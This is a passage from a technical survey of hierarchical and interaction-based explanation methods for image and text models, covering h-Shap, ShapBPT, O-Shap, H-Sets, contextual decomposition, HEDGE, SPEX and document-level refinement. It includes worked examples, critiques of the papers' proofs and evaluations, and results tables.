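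The final scores do add up, because step 4 replaces all the earlier ones. Each infected cell gets 1/4, its ordinary Shapley value, so the quadrants get 1/4 and 3/4. The Owen value would give 1/2 to the cell that is alone in its quadrant and 1/6 to each of the other three. So although h-Shap searches a hierarchy, its final scores do not depend on how the grid groups the cells.

Teneggi and colleagues prove that these scores are exact if the assumption holds for single pixels and $s = 1$. Real models do not meet this condition, because one pixel is not enough to recognise a cell. In their malaria images, the explanation failed at patches of 5 by 5 pixels, so the minimum size should be close to the object's size. For larger blocks, they guarantee only that the cosine similarity to the exact scores is at least $1/\sqrt{s}$, which is 0.1 for blocks of 100 pixels.

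Pruning can also lose the object entirely. Suppose a grid line cuts the only infected cell in two, and the model detects it only when both pieces are visible. The two quadrants each score 1/2, but when the search examines either one, it hides the other, so the model's output is always zero. The search then discards everything and returns an empty map for a positive image. Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge that objects split between quadrants are a problem and suggest averaging the results over shifted grids.

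h-Shap was tested on three yes-or-no tasks, which were to find a cross among coloured shapes, malaria parasites at one stage of growth in blood smears, and green traffic lights in street scenes. The tests used 600, 112 and 300 correctly classified images, respectively, and measured how well the highlighted pixels matched the known objects. h-Shap was more accurate than the other Shapley-based methods, including the Partition explainer, and 10 to 100 times faster. Only Grad-CAM was faster, but it was less accurate. All three tasks fit the method's assumption, so the results do not show how it performs when a large object fills the photograph.

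### ShapBPT

A grid can waste many queries finding an object's outline. If an image is eight columns wide and the object is in columns 3 to 6, the grid first cuts the object in half, and its blocks don't separate object from background until after the second level (10 queries). If the object is in columns 2 to 5, two of the four blocks still contain both, and separating them takes another 16 queries. A tree that cuts along the outline first needs only two queries to separate the object from the background.

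ShapBPT, the method of Rashid and colleagues, tries to build such a tree. It keeps the Partition explainer's recursion and budget, so its scores add up in the same way, but replaces the grid with a binary partition tree. The algorithm starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions with the smallest value of

$$\text{(squared colour range)} \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}},$$

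where all three quantities describe the merged region and the colour range is summed over the colour channels. For example, a merged region of 400 pixels with a squared colour range of 0.01 and a perimeter of 100 has a value of 40. One of only 45 pixels that crosses an edge, with a squared colour range of 0.25 and a perimeter of 36, has a value of 67.5. The larger but more uniform region therefore forms first. When all the pixels have merged, the explainer follows the tree in reverse, from the whole image down.

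On 100 photographs, Rashid and colleagues found that colour matters most in this formula. Leaving it out reduced the best overlap between the explanation and the object's hand-drawn outline by 24%, compared with 4% for the perimeter. They always kept the area, which prevents the tree from becoming lopsided.

They compared ShapBPT with the Partition explainer on a grid and with LIME, each with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 queries, as well as with gradient-based methods where the model allowed it:

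| Data | Model | Images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S50 photographs | ResNet-50 | 574 |
| ImageNet-S50 photographs | A formula that returns the visible share of the object | 574 |
| ImageNet-S50 photographs | SwinViT, a vision transformer | 621 |
| ImageNet-S50 photographs | ViT-Base-16, a vision transformer | 593 |
| MS-COCO photographs | Yolo11s, an object detector | 274 |
| CelebA faces (brown hair, eyeglasses) | A convolutional network | 400 |
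| MVTec hazelnuts with and without defects | A VAE-GAN, which reconstructs each image to reveal defects | 280 |

The paper also gives the number of face images as 106 and 436. Two measures track the model's output, one as the highest-ranked pixels are added to an empty image and the other as they are removed from the full image. The other two measure overlap with the object's outline, one averaged over all cut-offs and the other at the best cut-off.

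Rashid and colleagues report that ShapBPT consistently outperformed the grid and the other methods, and that 100 queries were enough for it to beat most of them. On ResNet-50, however, the grid did slightly better when pixels were added, and Grad-CAM's overlap was about as good. Their significance tests do not show that ShapBPT is better than the grid, because they reject only the hypothesis that all the methods have the same average.

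The clearest evidence comes from the formula. It is additive, so the exact pixel scores are the same for every tree, and errors arise only in blocks that contain both object and background. ShapBPT beat the grid at every budget in the main comparison. When Rashid and colleagues varied the budget from 100 to 2,000 queries, the grid needed far more queries to reach the same quality. This shows that the tree follows outlines efficiently, but it doesn't show that real classifiers rely on what lies inside them.

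With a real classifier, the choice of tree also affects the scores, even with an unlimited budget. Suppose a model requires all four patches of an object, and the grid's first cut puts one patch on the left and three on the right. The left patch gets a score of 1/2, and the remaining three share the other 1/2. A tree that first isolates the object and then divides it into pairs gives each patch 1/4. The grid's scores therefore depend on where the object lies in the frame.

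The overlap measures favour methods whose regions follow visible edges. Rashid and colleagues argue that these measures introduce no bias because all methods are tested in the same way. But if a model recognises a dog mainly by its face, an explanation that fills the dog's outline will score well even though much of the highlighted area is irrelevant to the model's decision. Measures based on the model's output avoid this problem, but they depend on how hidden pixels are replaced. Hiding a region that follows an outline can also leave a recognisable silhouette, which might affect the output.

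Twenty graduate students with a background in machine learning ranked four explanations for each of the same four images. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the 80 rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the grid in 6%. The preference for ShapBPT was statistically clear over the grid (p = 0.00008) but marginal over Grad-CAM and LIME (p = 0.08 and 0.09). Participants liked its sharp, uncluttered maps, but their preference is not evidence that the maps are correct.

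### O-Shap

ShapBPT builds its tree from colours and shapes, without regard to the model. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, also use the model's outputs. Their method works as follows:

1. Find edges in the image with the Canny edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, and treat the areas they enclose as the smallest segments.
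2. For each segment $G_i$, query the model with only that segment visible, which gives a score $f(G_i)$.
3. Merge adjacent segments with a small difference $|f(G_i) - f(G_j)|$. Repeat this on the merged segments until the whole image is one segment, usually after four or five levels.
4. Compute Owen values down the hierarchy to single pixels.

Unlike the binary trees above, this hierarchy can divide a region into several parts at once. The exact scores still add up, but the number of queries grows quickly with the number of parts because the method has to try every combination of them. Zhou and colleagues estimate that 50 features in a hierarchy of two groups, each with five subgroups of five features, take 4,096 queries. A full count of the masks needed for the Owen values of all 50 features gives 9,724, still a tiny fraction of the $2^{50}$ needed for ordinary Shapley values.

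Even this saving is not enough for whole photographs. By the paper's formula, a balanced five-level hierarchy over 224 by 224 pixels would take more than ten trillion queries, yet the reported time is 2.5 seconds per image. The implementation must therefore sample masks or stop at larger blocks. The published algorithm has no query budget and does not describe such a shortcut, so it is unclear whether the scores in the experiments add up exactly.

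Zhou and colleagues require a segmentation to have the "positive T-property", meaning that if the model assigns a segment to a category, it must also assign every larger segment containing it to that category. A grid can violate this if, for example, the model recognises a dog's face in one cell but not in the larger cell around it, where background dilutes the evidence.

The property is useful for a search that starts with large regions, because a region without a positive label then cannot contain a positive part. Whether it holds depends on the model as well as the segmentation. If any one instance is enough for a positive output, as h-Shap assumes, the property holds for every segmentation, even a grid. The scores of a region's parts can add up to the region's score whether or not the property holds.

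The proof that O-Shap's own segmentation has the property is unconvincing. It assumes that a merged segment scores the average of its parts, which need not hold for a neural network. It also assumes that merged segments always have similar scores. But merging continues until the whole image is one segment, so an object that scores 0.9 must eventually merge with a background that scores 0.1. Under the averaging assumption, the result would score 0.5 and could lose its positive label.

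One of the method's axioms is also too strong as printed. It requires equal scores for two pixels in a group if they are interchangeable when everything outside the group is hidden. In the earlier example, the model needs features 1 and 3, features 1 and 2 form one group, and the Owen values of 1 and 2 are 1/2 and 0. With feature 3 hidden, neither 1 nor 2 has any effect, so the axiom requires them to have equal scores. The Owen value therefore violates an axiom that is supposed to characterise it. The axiom should require equal scores only if the two pixels are also interchangeable when other groups are visible.

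In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues explained a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet-S50 with seven methods. The table shows the three most relevant ones. Higher is better in every row except the last:

| Measure | SHAP without a hierarchy | h-Shap | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the scores on the object | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
| Mean overlap with the object's outline | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
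| Agreement with the object's bounding box | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |
| F1 | 0.402 | 0.411 | 0.417 |
| AUC | 0.559 | 0.573 | 0.587 |
| Seconds per image | 3.65 | 0.48 | 2.52 |

O-Shap's clearest gain is in overlap with the outline. Its advantage in the first row is negligible, and it does considerably worse on bounding boxes. Zhou and colleagues give no error bars. They list a measure of how the prediction changes when features are perturbed but don't report it in their table of results, so the results show where the scores fall without testing whether they describe the model's behaviour.

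Their claims about speed need similar caution. They describe SHAP's running time as exponential in the number of pixels, but it rose only from 1.64 to 4.19 seconds when images grew from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 pixels, a 64-fold increase in pixel count. O-Shap's time rose tenfold, from 0.32 to 3.19 seconds. Both sets of timings must come from approximations that use a limited number of queries.

To test the segmentation itself, Zhou and colleagues ran O-Shap with a grid, with superpixels from the standard SLIC algorithm and with their own segments. They compared the results only by looking at heatmaps of six images. The heatmaps appear sharper with their own segments, but six images are too few to establish a general advantage. The comparison between ShapBPT and the grid is stronger evidence for data-driven regions, because it covers hundreds of images and changes only the tree. Neither paper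 compares ShapBPT with O-Shap.

Zhou and colleagues also explained a model of census data and found that correlations among O-Shap's scores resembled those among the features. They count this as an advantage, but a model can rely on one feature and ignore another closely correlated with it. A faithful explanation should then give the two features quite different scores.

### H-Sets

Modern segmentation models find objects more reliably than methods based on colour or edges, but their output can't be used directly in these recursions. Rashid and colleagues point out that the Segment Anything Model (SAM) produces masks that overlap and have no parent–child order, while the Owen value requires separate regions, each nested in a larger one. They suggest painting the masks from largest to smallest to remove the overlaps, then merging neighbours into a tree, but leave this to future work.

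Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, use SAM without building a tree. They look for sets of pixels that affect the output jointly and give each set one score. Within a SAM region, they start from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score, then calculate the mixed second derivative

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

for that pixel and each other pixel. This measures how much changing one pixel alters the effect of the other, and is zero if their effects simply add up. Pixels whose value exceeds a threshold join the set. If the set is still below its maximum size, the search continues from the pixel that interacts most strongly. The method usually returns five sets per image.

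The threshold keeps only pairs of pixels that interact positively. If either pixel is enough on its own, as in $f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, the mixed second derivative is −1, so the pair is excluded. Like Integrated Gradients, the method needs derivatives of the model. Many networks use ReLU, which consists of two straight pieces and so has no useful second derivative. Mehrotra and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation, so the interactions they find are those of the smoothed network, which differs slightly from the original.

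The method scores a set of pixels by measuring how fast the output changes in the direction of those pixels at points along a path from a baseline image to the input. It takes the absolute value at each point, averages along the path, and combines the results for randomly chosen subsets of the set. Because of the absolute value, a score can show that a set matters but not that it counts against the class.

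Mehrotra and colleagues require scores to be superadditive, so the score of two separate sets of pixels taken together can exceed the sum of their individual scores but cannot fall below it. This suits pixels that are needed together, but not pixels that can replace each other, because their interaction is negative. The method also requires the sets' scores to add up to no more than the change in the model's output from the baseline to the input.

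The published formulas do not satisfy both requirements. For example, if $f = x_1 + x_2$, both pixels are 1 and the baseline is zero, the output changes by 2. The rate of change is 1 for either pixel alone and $\sqrt2$ for the pair, because the method scales each direction to length 1. If a set's score is the sum over its subsets, the pair scores $1 + 1 + \sqrt2 \approx 3.41$, which exceeds the change in output. If the score is the average over the subsets, including the empty one, each pixel scores 0.5 and the pair scores 0.85, which is less than the pixels' total of 1, so superadditivity fails. In both cases, the pair also receives a positive score although the two pixels do not interact.

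Mehrotra and colleagues tested their method with four types of convolutional network on ImageNet photographs and on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. They report that its maps are sparser and more faithful than those of earlier interaction methods. According to the supplement to *H-Sets*, the method takes an average of 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet image, depending on the network, while Integrated Gradients takes a quarter of a second or less.

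## When does a phrase count for more or less than its words?

Suppose a sentiment model reads "not bad" and gives a probability of 0.8 that it is positive. With only "not" visible, the probability is 0.4. With only "bad" visible, it is 0.1, and with both words hidden, it is 0.5. Let the score of each piece be the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative". In this invented example, "not" then scores −0.2, "bad" scores −0.8, and the phrase scores 0.6. Both words count as negative, but the phrase counts as positive. The interaction is

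$$0.6 - (-0.2 - 0.8) = 1.6.$$

The Shapley value adds half of the interaction to each word, which gives 0.6 to "not" and 0 to "bad". These scores add up to the phrase's score, but they suggest that "bad" has no effect on the model's output. The methods below instead keep a negative score for "bad" and let the phrase's score differ from the sum of its words' scores.

### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch and colleagues developed an early method of this kind, contextual decomposition (CD), in Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), *Beyond Word Importance*. It explains LSTMs, which are neural networks that read a text one word at a time and update an internal state after each word. CD splits every internal quantity into a part $u$ that comes from the chosen phrase alone and a part $r$ that involves the rest of the text. When the network multiplies two such quantities, the product is

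$$(u_a + r_a)(u_b + r_b) = u_a u_b + (u_a r_b + r_a u_b + r_a r_b).$$

Leaving aside the network's constant terms, CD credits only $u_a u_b$ to the phrase. For a curved function such as tanh, it averages the effect of adding $u$ before $r$ and after it:

$$u' = \tfrac12\bigl[\tanh(u) - \tanh(0)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[\tanh(u + r) - \tanh(r)\bigr].$$

A phrase's score need not equal the sum of its words' scores, because products of the two words in "not bad" stay in $u$ when the phrase is "not bad" but go to $r$ when the phrase is only "bad".

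Murdoch and colleagues tested this on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), film reviews with sentiment labels for both phrases and sentences. To get the interaction in a negated phrase, they subtracted the scores of the negation word and of the words it negates from the phrase's score. The interactions for positive phrases such as "isn't a bad film" were clearly separate from those for negative phrases such as "isn't very interesting". With leave-one-out scores (the change in output after removing a piece of text), the two groups overlapped. CD also produces a vector for each interaction, and the nearest neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails".

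They also looked for reviews in which a long phrase has the opposite sentiment to the whole review. Summing the Integrated Gradients scores of the words gave a negative total for 87% of the positive phrases. CD separated positive from negative phrases much better. But the labels record how people read a phrase, which may differ from how it affected the model. In "she can act, but it gets harder to understand her choices", the praise prepares the reader for criticism, so a model might use it as evidence of a negative review.

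CD's division of credit is also approximate. According to *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), CD cannot exactly compute the effect of particular words, and it introduces further error when it divides credit between a phrase and the phrase's interactions with the context.

### Agglomerative contextual decomposition

CD scores any phrase a user chooses, but a text contains too many phrases to inspect them all. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, added a search for phrases worth showing and named the method agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD). They also extended CD to convolutional networks, which required a rule for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. ACD assigns $\text{ReLU}(u)$ to the phrase. If $u = 2$ and $r = -3$, the output is 0, but the phrase gets 2 and the rest gets −2. CD's averaging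 rule would have given the phrase 1.

The search builds phrases from single words:

1. Score every word and put the words in a queue, ranked by score.
2. Move the highest-ranked groups from the queue to the hierarchy.
3. Extend each of these groups by one adjacent word. Rank each extension by how much it raises the group's score, and add it to the queue.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the hierarchy covers the text.

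In a toy example from Singh and colleagues, "very" and "good" form a strongly positive phrase, which turns negative when "not" joins it.

They call the rise in score an interaction, but it also includes the added word's own effect. Extending "not" to "not bad" raises the score by 0.8, while the interaction is 1.6. In a purely additive model, the rise would equal the added word's own score and the search would still build phrases, so a phrase's presence in the hierarchy is not evidence that its words interact.

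The hierarchy can help locate an error. One LSTM wrongly classified a negative review as positive. ACD showed that the model correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. The error appeared only when the two phrases merged and their combined score was positive.

To test whether such displays help people, Singh and colleagues asked eleven graduate students to identify the more accurate of two models from explanations of their predictions. The weaker model was a copy of the stronger one with some of its weights shuffled, which lowered accuracy on SST from 85.8% to 79.8%. On SST, the students did significantly better with ACD than with Integrated Gradients or occlusion, but not significantly better than with CD, which lacks the hierarchy. On ImageNet photographs, they beat guessing only with ACD, and the evidence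 that it worked better than the other methods was weak (p between 0.07 and 0.15). For text, these results support phrase scores more than they support the hierarchy. The students also ranked ACD highest on both datasets for making them trust a model, but a misleading explanation can inspire trust too.

### Sampling and occlusion

Jin and colleagues object that CD and ACD scores still depend on the words around the phrase through $r$, which appears in CD's averaging formula and, in ACD, affects how much of each layer's constant term goes to the phrase. This matters because one can't measure what "not" adds to "bad" if the score of "bad" already includes the effect of "not". In "not bad", for example, leave-one-out gives "bad" a positive score of 0.8.

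Their method, sampling and occlusion (SOC), averages over different contexts:

1. Hide the words near the phrase, ten in the main experiments.
2. Use a language model to fill the gaps with plausible words, and repeat this 20 times.
3. For each new context, query the classifier with the phrase present and with padding in its place, and subtract the second output from the first.
4. Average the 20 differences.

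Most of the new contexts for the word "bad" will not contain "not". If "bad" contributes −0.8 in 18 contexts and 0.8 in two that contain a negation, its score averages −0.64. The two words in the phrase "not bad" stay together in every context, so the phrase's score includes their joint effect.

Scoring a phrase takes 40 queries, so scoring all 39 words and phrases in a binary hierarchy over 20 words takes up to 1,560. SOC treats the classifier as a black box. A variant, SCD, applies the same sampling to CD's calculations inside the network.

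Replacing the context changes what the score means. If a review also contains "brilliant", removing "not bad" may have no effect on the model's output, but SOC will still give the phrase a high score if most of the sampled contexts lack other praise. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that SOC explanations partly describe the model's general behaviour.

They compared word scores with the coefficients of a simple linear model and phrase scores with the human labels in SST. The table gives the correlations. GradSHAP is an additive method based on gradients. "Phrase alone" means giving the classifier only the phrase and using its output as the score.

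| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| SCD | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| GradSHAP | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Phrase alone | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Occlusion in the original context | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| CD | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| ACD | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

SOC clearly leads on BERT, but the results do not show that non-additive scores are better in general, since GradSHAP, which is additive, did much better than CD and ACD. Both references also describe the usual meaning of a word or phrase, which favours a method that averages over contexts.

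A model's response to a phrase alone can be a poor guide to how it uses the same words in a sentence. Jin and colleagues showed this by training another LSTM with reversed labels for isolated words. It classified full sentences as accurately as before, but the word correlation for phrases scored alone fell to −0.38, while SOC's stayed above 0.60.

### HEDGE

HEDGE, which Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020) present in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, starts from the full text and divides it:

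1. For every possible cut, measure the interaction between the two pieces it would create.
2. Make the cut with the weakest interaction.
3. Score the two new pieces.
4. Repeat until only single words remain.

Suppose the text is "acting not bad" and "acting" has no effect on the model. HEDGE measures interactions in the probability of the predicted class. The interaction across a cut after "acting" is $0.8 - 0.5 - 0.8 + 0.5 = 0$, and across a cut after "not" it is $0.8 - 0.4 - 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.8$. HEDGE therefore cuts after "acting" and keeps "not bad" together. For later cuts, it averages the interaction over different combinations of present and hidden neighbouring pieces.

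HEDGE's published formula splits text where the interaction is lowest, not where it is closest to zero. If either "boring" or "disappointing" is enough for a negative prediction, their interaction is negative, so HEDGE would separate them before it separated two words that do not interact. The hierarchy is therefore better at showing words that depend on each other than words that can replace each other.

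To score a piece of text, HEDGE hides everything else and takes the probability of the predicted class minus the highest probability of any other class. The scores in the "not bad" example follow this formula. Like scoring a phrase alone, this method relies on the model's response to a fragment. It doesn't subtract the score of an empty text, so if a model gives an empty text a 0.7 probability of being positive and 0.3 of being negative, a word with no effect scores 0.4.

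Chen and colleagues removed the top 20% of words from SST sentences and measured the drop in the predicted probability. With BERT, the average drop was 0.479 for HEDGE, 0.464 for leave-one-out and 0.134 for LIME. This test uses only the single-word scores, so it does not evaluate the hierarchy.

The HEDGE paper evaluates phrases by scattering the words of the highest-scoring phrase through the sentence. For an LSTM on SST, this lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.020 for HEDGE's phrases and 0.015 for ACD's. With BERT, the drop for HEDGE's phrases was 0.124. Scattering almost any phrase damages a sentence, so a comparison with random phrases would have made these numbers more informative.

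Nine crowd workers tried to guess an LSTM's predictions for 100 reviews from the highest-scoring word or phrase in each. They guessed correctly 89% of the time when HEDGE did the scoring, 85% with LIME and 68% with ACD, though HEDGE's four-point lead over LIME is small for 100 reviews. BERT correctly classified a review containing "not a bad", while an LSTM misclassified it. HEDGE detected the interaction between the phrase's words in BERT but not in the LSTM, which responded to "bad" alone.

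### Words that are not adjacent

ACD and HEDGE only form groups of adjacent words. Ju and colleagues removed this restriction and built their hierarchies from an existing attribution method, such as leave-one-out or LIME. They measure the interaction between groups $i$ and $j$ as

$$\phi_{ij} = |a_i - a_{i \setminus j}| + |a_j - a_{j \setminus i}|,$$

where $a_i$ is the score of group $i$ and $a_{i \setminus j}$ is its score after removing group $j$. At each step, they merge the two groups with the largest value, wherever these occur in the text.

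With leave-one-out, "not" scores 1.4 when "bad" is present and −0.2 when it is absent, a difference of 1.6. "Bad" scores 0.8 with "not" and −0.8 without it, also a difference of 1.6. The two differences add up to 3.2, twice the interaction. Because this method uses absolute values, it also groups words that can replace each other.

For LIME, after removing a group, the researchers refit the surrogate to the existing masks that hide that group, which are about half of the sample, so they need no new queries. For leave-one-out, a text of 20 words requires 361 interaction scores at three queries each, or 1,083 queries in total, though storing earlier outputs saves about half.

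Ju and colleagues tested their method with BERT on SST and on MNLI, where the model judges whether one statement follows from another. They removed the highest-ranked 10% or 20% of words, either by deleting them or by replacing them with padding. The table gives the average drop in the predicted probability, in percentage points:

| Method | Average drop |
|---|---|
| ACD | 47.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 52.5 |
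| HEDGE | 54.7 |
| LIME | 62.5 |
| Hierarchy built from leave-one-out | 63.6 |
| Hierarchy built from LIME | 68.5 |

On both datasets, allowing distant words to merge gave better results than merging only neighbours. Random merging hardly helped on MNLI, so the gains came from choosing the right groups. Ju and colleagues ran no human study, and they warn that this measure tends to favour methods based on erasing words.

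Their results also cast doubt on the earlier comparison between HEDGE and LIME. After deleting 20% of the words in SST, they found a drop of 44.1 points for HEDGE, close to the 47.9 that Chen and colleagues reported. For LIME, using 2,000 samples per text, they found a drop of 55.8 points, against 13.4 in the earlier study. A difference in LIME's settings is a likely explanation, so HEDGE's advantage in the earlier study may have come from a poorly tuned baseline.

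Later work has focused on speed and on groups that make sense to readers. *PE* (2024) calls Ju and colleagues' search time-consuming and criticises both that search and HEDGE for ignoring syntax and meaning. *CafGa* (2025) describes a shift from decomposing particular networks to methods that work with any model, and stresses that modern language models can connect words that are far apart.

### Interactions in current language models

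Recent methods often do without the tree and search directly for the few interactions that matter. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) fits a surrogate that contains interactions as well as single features. In the paper's example, "Her acting never fails to impress", ordinary single-word scores are positive for both "never" and "fails" but don't capture the double negative.

SPEX uses a Fourier transform, which assigns a coefficient to each set of features. It predicts an output by adding up all the coefficients, reversing the sign of each one once for every hidden feature in its set. For "not bad", the constant is −0.1, "not" has 0.3, "bad" has 0, and the pair has 0.4. With both words visible, these add up to 0.6. With "not" hidden, they give $-0.1 - 0.3 + 0 - 0.4 = -0.8$, the score of "bad" alone. The pair's coefficient is a quarter of the interaction of 1.6, so comparing interaction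 scores from different methods requires knowing how each method defines them.

A text of 100 words has too many sets of words to test one by one. SPEX assumes that nearly all coefficients are close to zero and chooses masks using an error-correcting code, so that the pattern of outputs reveals which sets have large coefficients. It can handle about 1,000 features. Kang and colleagues tested it on film reviews with DistilBERT and on two question-answering datasets with Llama-3.2-3B. They measured how well each surrogate predicted the model's outputs on 10,000 new random masks per text. For long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score only individual features.

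In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction SPEX found joined exactly the three sentences people had marked as necessary. In another example, GPT-4o mini failed a harmless version of the trolley problem 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave both occurrences of "trolley" strongly negative scores. SPEX also found a negative interaction that joined them with "pulling" and "lever". This interaction suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle instead of the altered one.

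The number of queries remains high, at about 20,000 for 100 features according to *ProxySPEX* (2025). The paper also reports that when a large group of features interacts in a language model, smaller groups within it often do too. This helps hierarchical methods, because a search that starts with pairs can then find larger groups.

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) compares interactions across many language models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Interactions shared across models tend to involve few tokens, while those specific to one model more often involve many. A list limited to pairs and triples may therefore omit much of what distinguishes one model from another. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) presents interactions between pairs of tokens alongside ordinary token scores for eight Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It evaluates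 the interactions by how highly they rank pairs that people marked as belonging together, which tests agreement with human judgement rather than with the model's behaviour.

### Additive scores with a separate interaction term

Additive scores account for the whole prediction but hide the interaction, while non-additive word scores leave the positive output for "not bad" unexplained. Listing the interaction separately, as with "not interesting", solves both problems if nothing counts twice:

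| What the explanation lists | "not" | "bad" | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word alone | −0.2 | −0.8 | – | −1.0 |
| Shapley values | 0.6 | 0 | – | 0.6 |
| Each word alone, and the interaction | −0.2 | −0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Shapley values, and the interaction | 0.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The last row counts the interaction twice, because the Shapley values already contain it. One can avoid this by splitting each Shapley value into the word's own effect and its share of the interaction. The value for "not" is then $-0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6$, and the value for "bad" is $-0.8 + 0.8 = 0$. The scores still add up, and the split shows that "bad" is negative by itself.

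This also distinguishes the two rules that give the same Shapley values. Each word's total of 0.5 is 1 − 0.5 if either word is enough, and 0 + 0.5 if both are necessary.

Longer texts have too many possible interactions to list. A binary hierarchy reports only one surplus for each merge, which is the score of the merged phrase minus the scores of its two pieces. When we add up all the word scores and surpluses, every intermediate phrase's score is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the score of the whole text. The score of a 20-word text is therefore the sum of 20 word scores and 19 surpluses, whichever method produced the phrase scores.

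However, the surpluses depend on the tree. If "acting" and "not" merge first, the surplus of 1.6 appears when "bad" joins "acting not", as if "acting" were involved. If each phrase's score is the model's output for that phrase alone minus its output for an empty text, the surplus at a merge is the sum of all interactions that involve words from both pieces. Positive and negative interactions can cancel, so a surplus of zero does not prove that the pieces are independent.

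The fixed sentences of a nested input create a similar difficulty. In the three-word text with output $z_1z_2z_3$, every word and both sentences score 0 alone, and the whole output is an interaction between the sentences. This describes the model exactly but does not show how to rank the sentences. The Owen value gives each sentence 1/2, which shows that they are equally necessary. A reader therefore needs the additive scores to compare the sentences, and the interaction to see that the output depends on having both.

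Letting each sentence's score differ from the sum of its word scores would easily add an interaction term to C2FA, but if that difference is unconstrained, any two sets of scores satisfy the condition and joint estimation becomes two separate fits. The difference would also include sampling error, missingness bias and the effects of penalties or a missing constant term. Measuring an interaction requires a surrogate that includes it, fitted to masks that hide the interacting parts both separately and together.

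Even then, interactions are harder to estimate than single effects. The interaction of two words combines four outputs, so if each output varies irregularly with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the interaction varies by $2\sigma$. The interaction of five words combines 32 outputs and varies by about $5.7\sigma$. Kang and colleagues avoid some of this noise by fitting the Fourier coefficients first and deriving the interactions from the fitted surrogate. Their method still fails if too many interactions matter, and they acknowledge that reading a list of interactions by hand can be slow.

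## How are long documents explained from paragraph down to word?

Suppose a document has 100 sentences of 20 words each. Scoring every word by removing it alone takes 2,000 queries, while scoring every sentence this way takes 100, plus one query in either case for the intact document. Each query runs the model on nearly the whole document, so scoring every word means processing about 4 million words.

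Top-down refinement scores the sentences first, then only the words in the highest-scoring ones. For the top five sentences, this takes 100 + 5 × 20 = 200 queries, a tenth of the cost of scoring every word. If the document also has 20 paragraphs of five sentences each, one can begin with those. Scoring the paragraphs, the 25 sentences in the best five paragraphs and the 100 words in the best five sentences takes 145 queries. Regression methods need several queries per unit, which multiplies all these numbers:

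| Units scored | One query per unit | Ten queries per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Every word | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Every sentence | 100 | 1,000 |
| Every sentence, then the words of the top five | 200 | 2,000 |
| Every sentence, then the words of the top five together with the other 95 sentences | 295 | 2,950 |
| Paragraphs, then sentences, then words | 145 | 1,450 |

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists refinement among several existing ways to reduce computation, along with smaller proxy models and KV caching, which stores a model's intermediate results. Most language models read from left to right, so a query without sentence 60 can reuse the stored results for the first 59, which saves about half of the reading on average. The paper studies how few queries can approximate the effects of all single removals at once, under an assumption about the model's stability.

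### Sentence scores and word scores

Sentence scores take less computation than word scores, and early work on transformers examined whether they are also more reliable. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared scores for sentences and for tokens (words or pieces of words), using BERT and three related models on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. They obtained sentence scores either directly, by hiding whole sentences, or indirectly, by adding up token scores.

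Across ten runs of Kernel SHAP on the same text, the top quarter of sentences by direct score changed less than the top quarter of tokens in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Indirect scores often varied more than token scores, as expected when errors accumulate in a sum. The direct method was more stable partly because each run used slightly more than 2,048 masks. A text of up to eleven sentences has at most 2,048 possible masks, so its sentence scores can be exact.

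Zafar and colleagues also trained each model twice from different random starting points and compared the explanations. For BERT on film reviews, the two models' explanations had exactly the same sentences in the top quarter in 53% of cases, but never exactly the same tokens. The token explanations agreed better on Wikipedia articles.

Another test compared each trained model with a copy whose weights outside the encoder were random. The two models' explanations should differ. For BERT on film reviews, their top sentences had no overlap in 49% of cases, compared with 8% for their top tokens. This is weak evidence in favor of sentences, because two randomly chosen pairs of sentences from a text of eight have no overlap 54% of the time, whereas two random sets of 50 tokens out of 200 almost always overlap.

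Crowd workers then labelled texts in which the top-scoring 10% was highlighted:

| Texts | No highlighting | Words highlighted | Sentences highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (positive or negative) | 87% correct | 80% | 84% |
| Wikipedia articles (promotional or neutral) | 62% correct | 61% | 65% |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that sentences help people significantly more than words do, but neither difference in accuracy was significant after their correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.03 against a threshold of 0.017, and p = 0.10). On film reviews, people did best with no highlighting.

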